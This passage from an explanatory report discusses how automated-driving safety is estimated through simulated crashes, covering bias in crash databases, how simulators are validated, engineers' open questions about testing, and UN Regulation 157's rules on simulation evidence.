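The road record is too limited to measure death rates, so Waymo uses reconstructed crashes. Its researchers simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These simulations are good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but they cannot include crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as one caused by a sensor fault.

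Simulated crashes also depend on the records used to generate them. Wu (2026) explains in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* that the usual records are biased in opposite directions. Everyday driving data contain few severe crashes, and traffic models learned from them may not reproduce the abrupt manoeuvres that lead to one. Databases of investigated crashes leave out milder ones. The main American database requires that at least one vehicle was towed, and the German one that somebody was injured. If testers draw many scenarios from a model fitted to either source, they can get a very precise estimate for the wrong population of crashes.

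Wu combines the sources and reweights the synthetic crashes to match, then tests whether they are close enough to real ones. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it has too little power to find a difference when there are few real crashes, and it detects differences too small to matter when there are a great many. The alternative is to decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable, say 2 km/h in mean impact speed, and calculate the probability that the true difference lies within that margin. Scarce data then make the simulator harder to validate. So far the scenario generation covers only rear-end crashes between vehicles travelling in a straight line.

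### What engineers and regulators ask for

In the 2026 industry review *From Research to Practice*, four engineers at a long-established car manufacturer proposed twelve open questions about testing automated driving. Five engineers, including one of those four, rated the questions' importance and urgency out of five. How to validate a simulator and manage its gap from reality scored 4.2, and how to reuse safety evidence across rapid software updates scored 3.8. Two questions about driving systems built as one large network scored highest, at 4.4: how that design changes testing, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The reviewers found only one relevant study on completeness, compared with sixteen on generating critical scenarios.

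When the reviewers presented subset simulation combined with Markov chain sampling, the engineers said they already used similar techniques. Their main difficulty was the number of dimensions, because even a simple scenario has many parameters, and they could not tell which of these the published studies had varied and which they had held fixed. The sampling error does not include the effect of fixed parameters, so an interval may be narrow partly because the tester did not vary them.

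They also doubted the realism of many generated scenarios and asked how researchers had ensured the quality of their simulations. They preferred methods that learn the scenario distribution from recorded traffic. Much of their own material is recorded drives that they cannot yet freely alter. This limits both importance sampling and splitting, which need a simulator that responds to new disturbances. This was one company, and the views of the two dozen or so people involved may not represent the industry's.

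Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence. Wu cites United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, which lets a manufacturer use simulation to verify its safety concept, especially for situations that are hard to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer has to show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

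Such a correlation is easiest to show for quantities that a track test can produce on demand, such as braking distance or the gap left when another car cuts in. It is evidence about the simulator's share of the total error. A track test follows a script, so it cannot measure how often drivers cut in that closely on real roads. For a violation that happens once in a million runs, that frequency may be the largest source of uncertainty.
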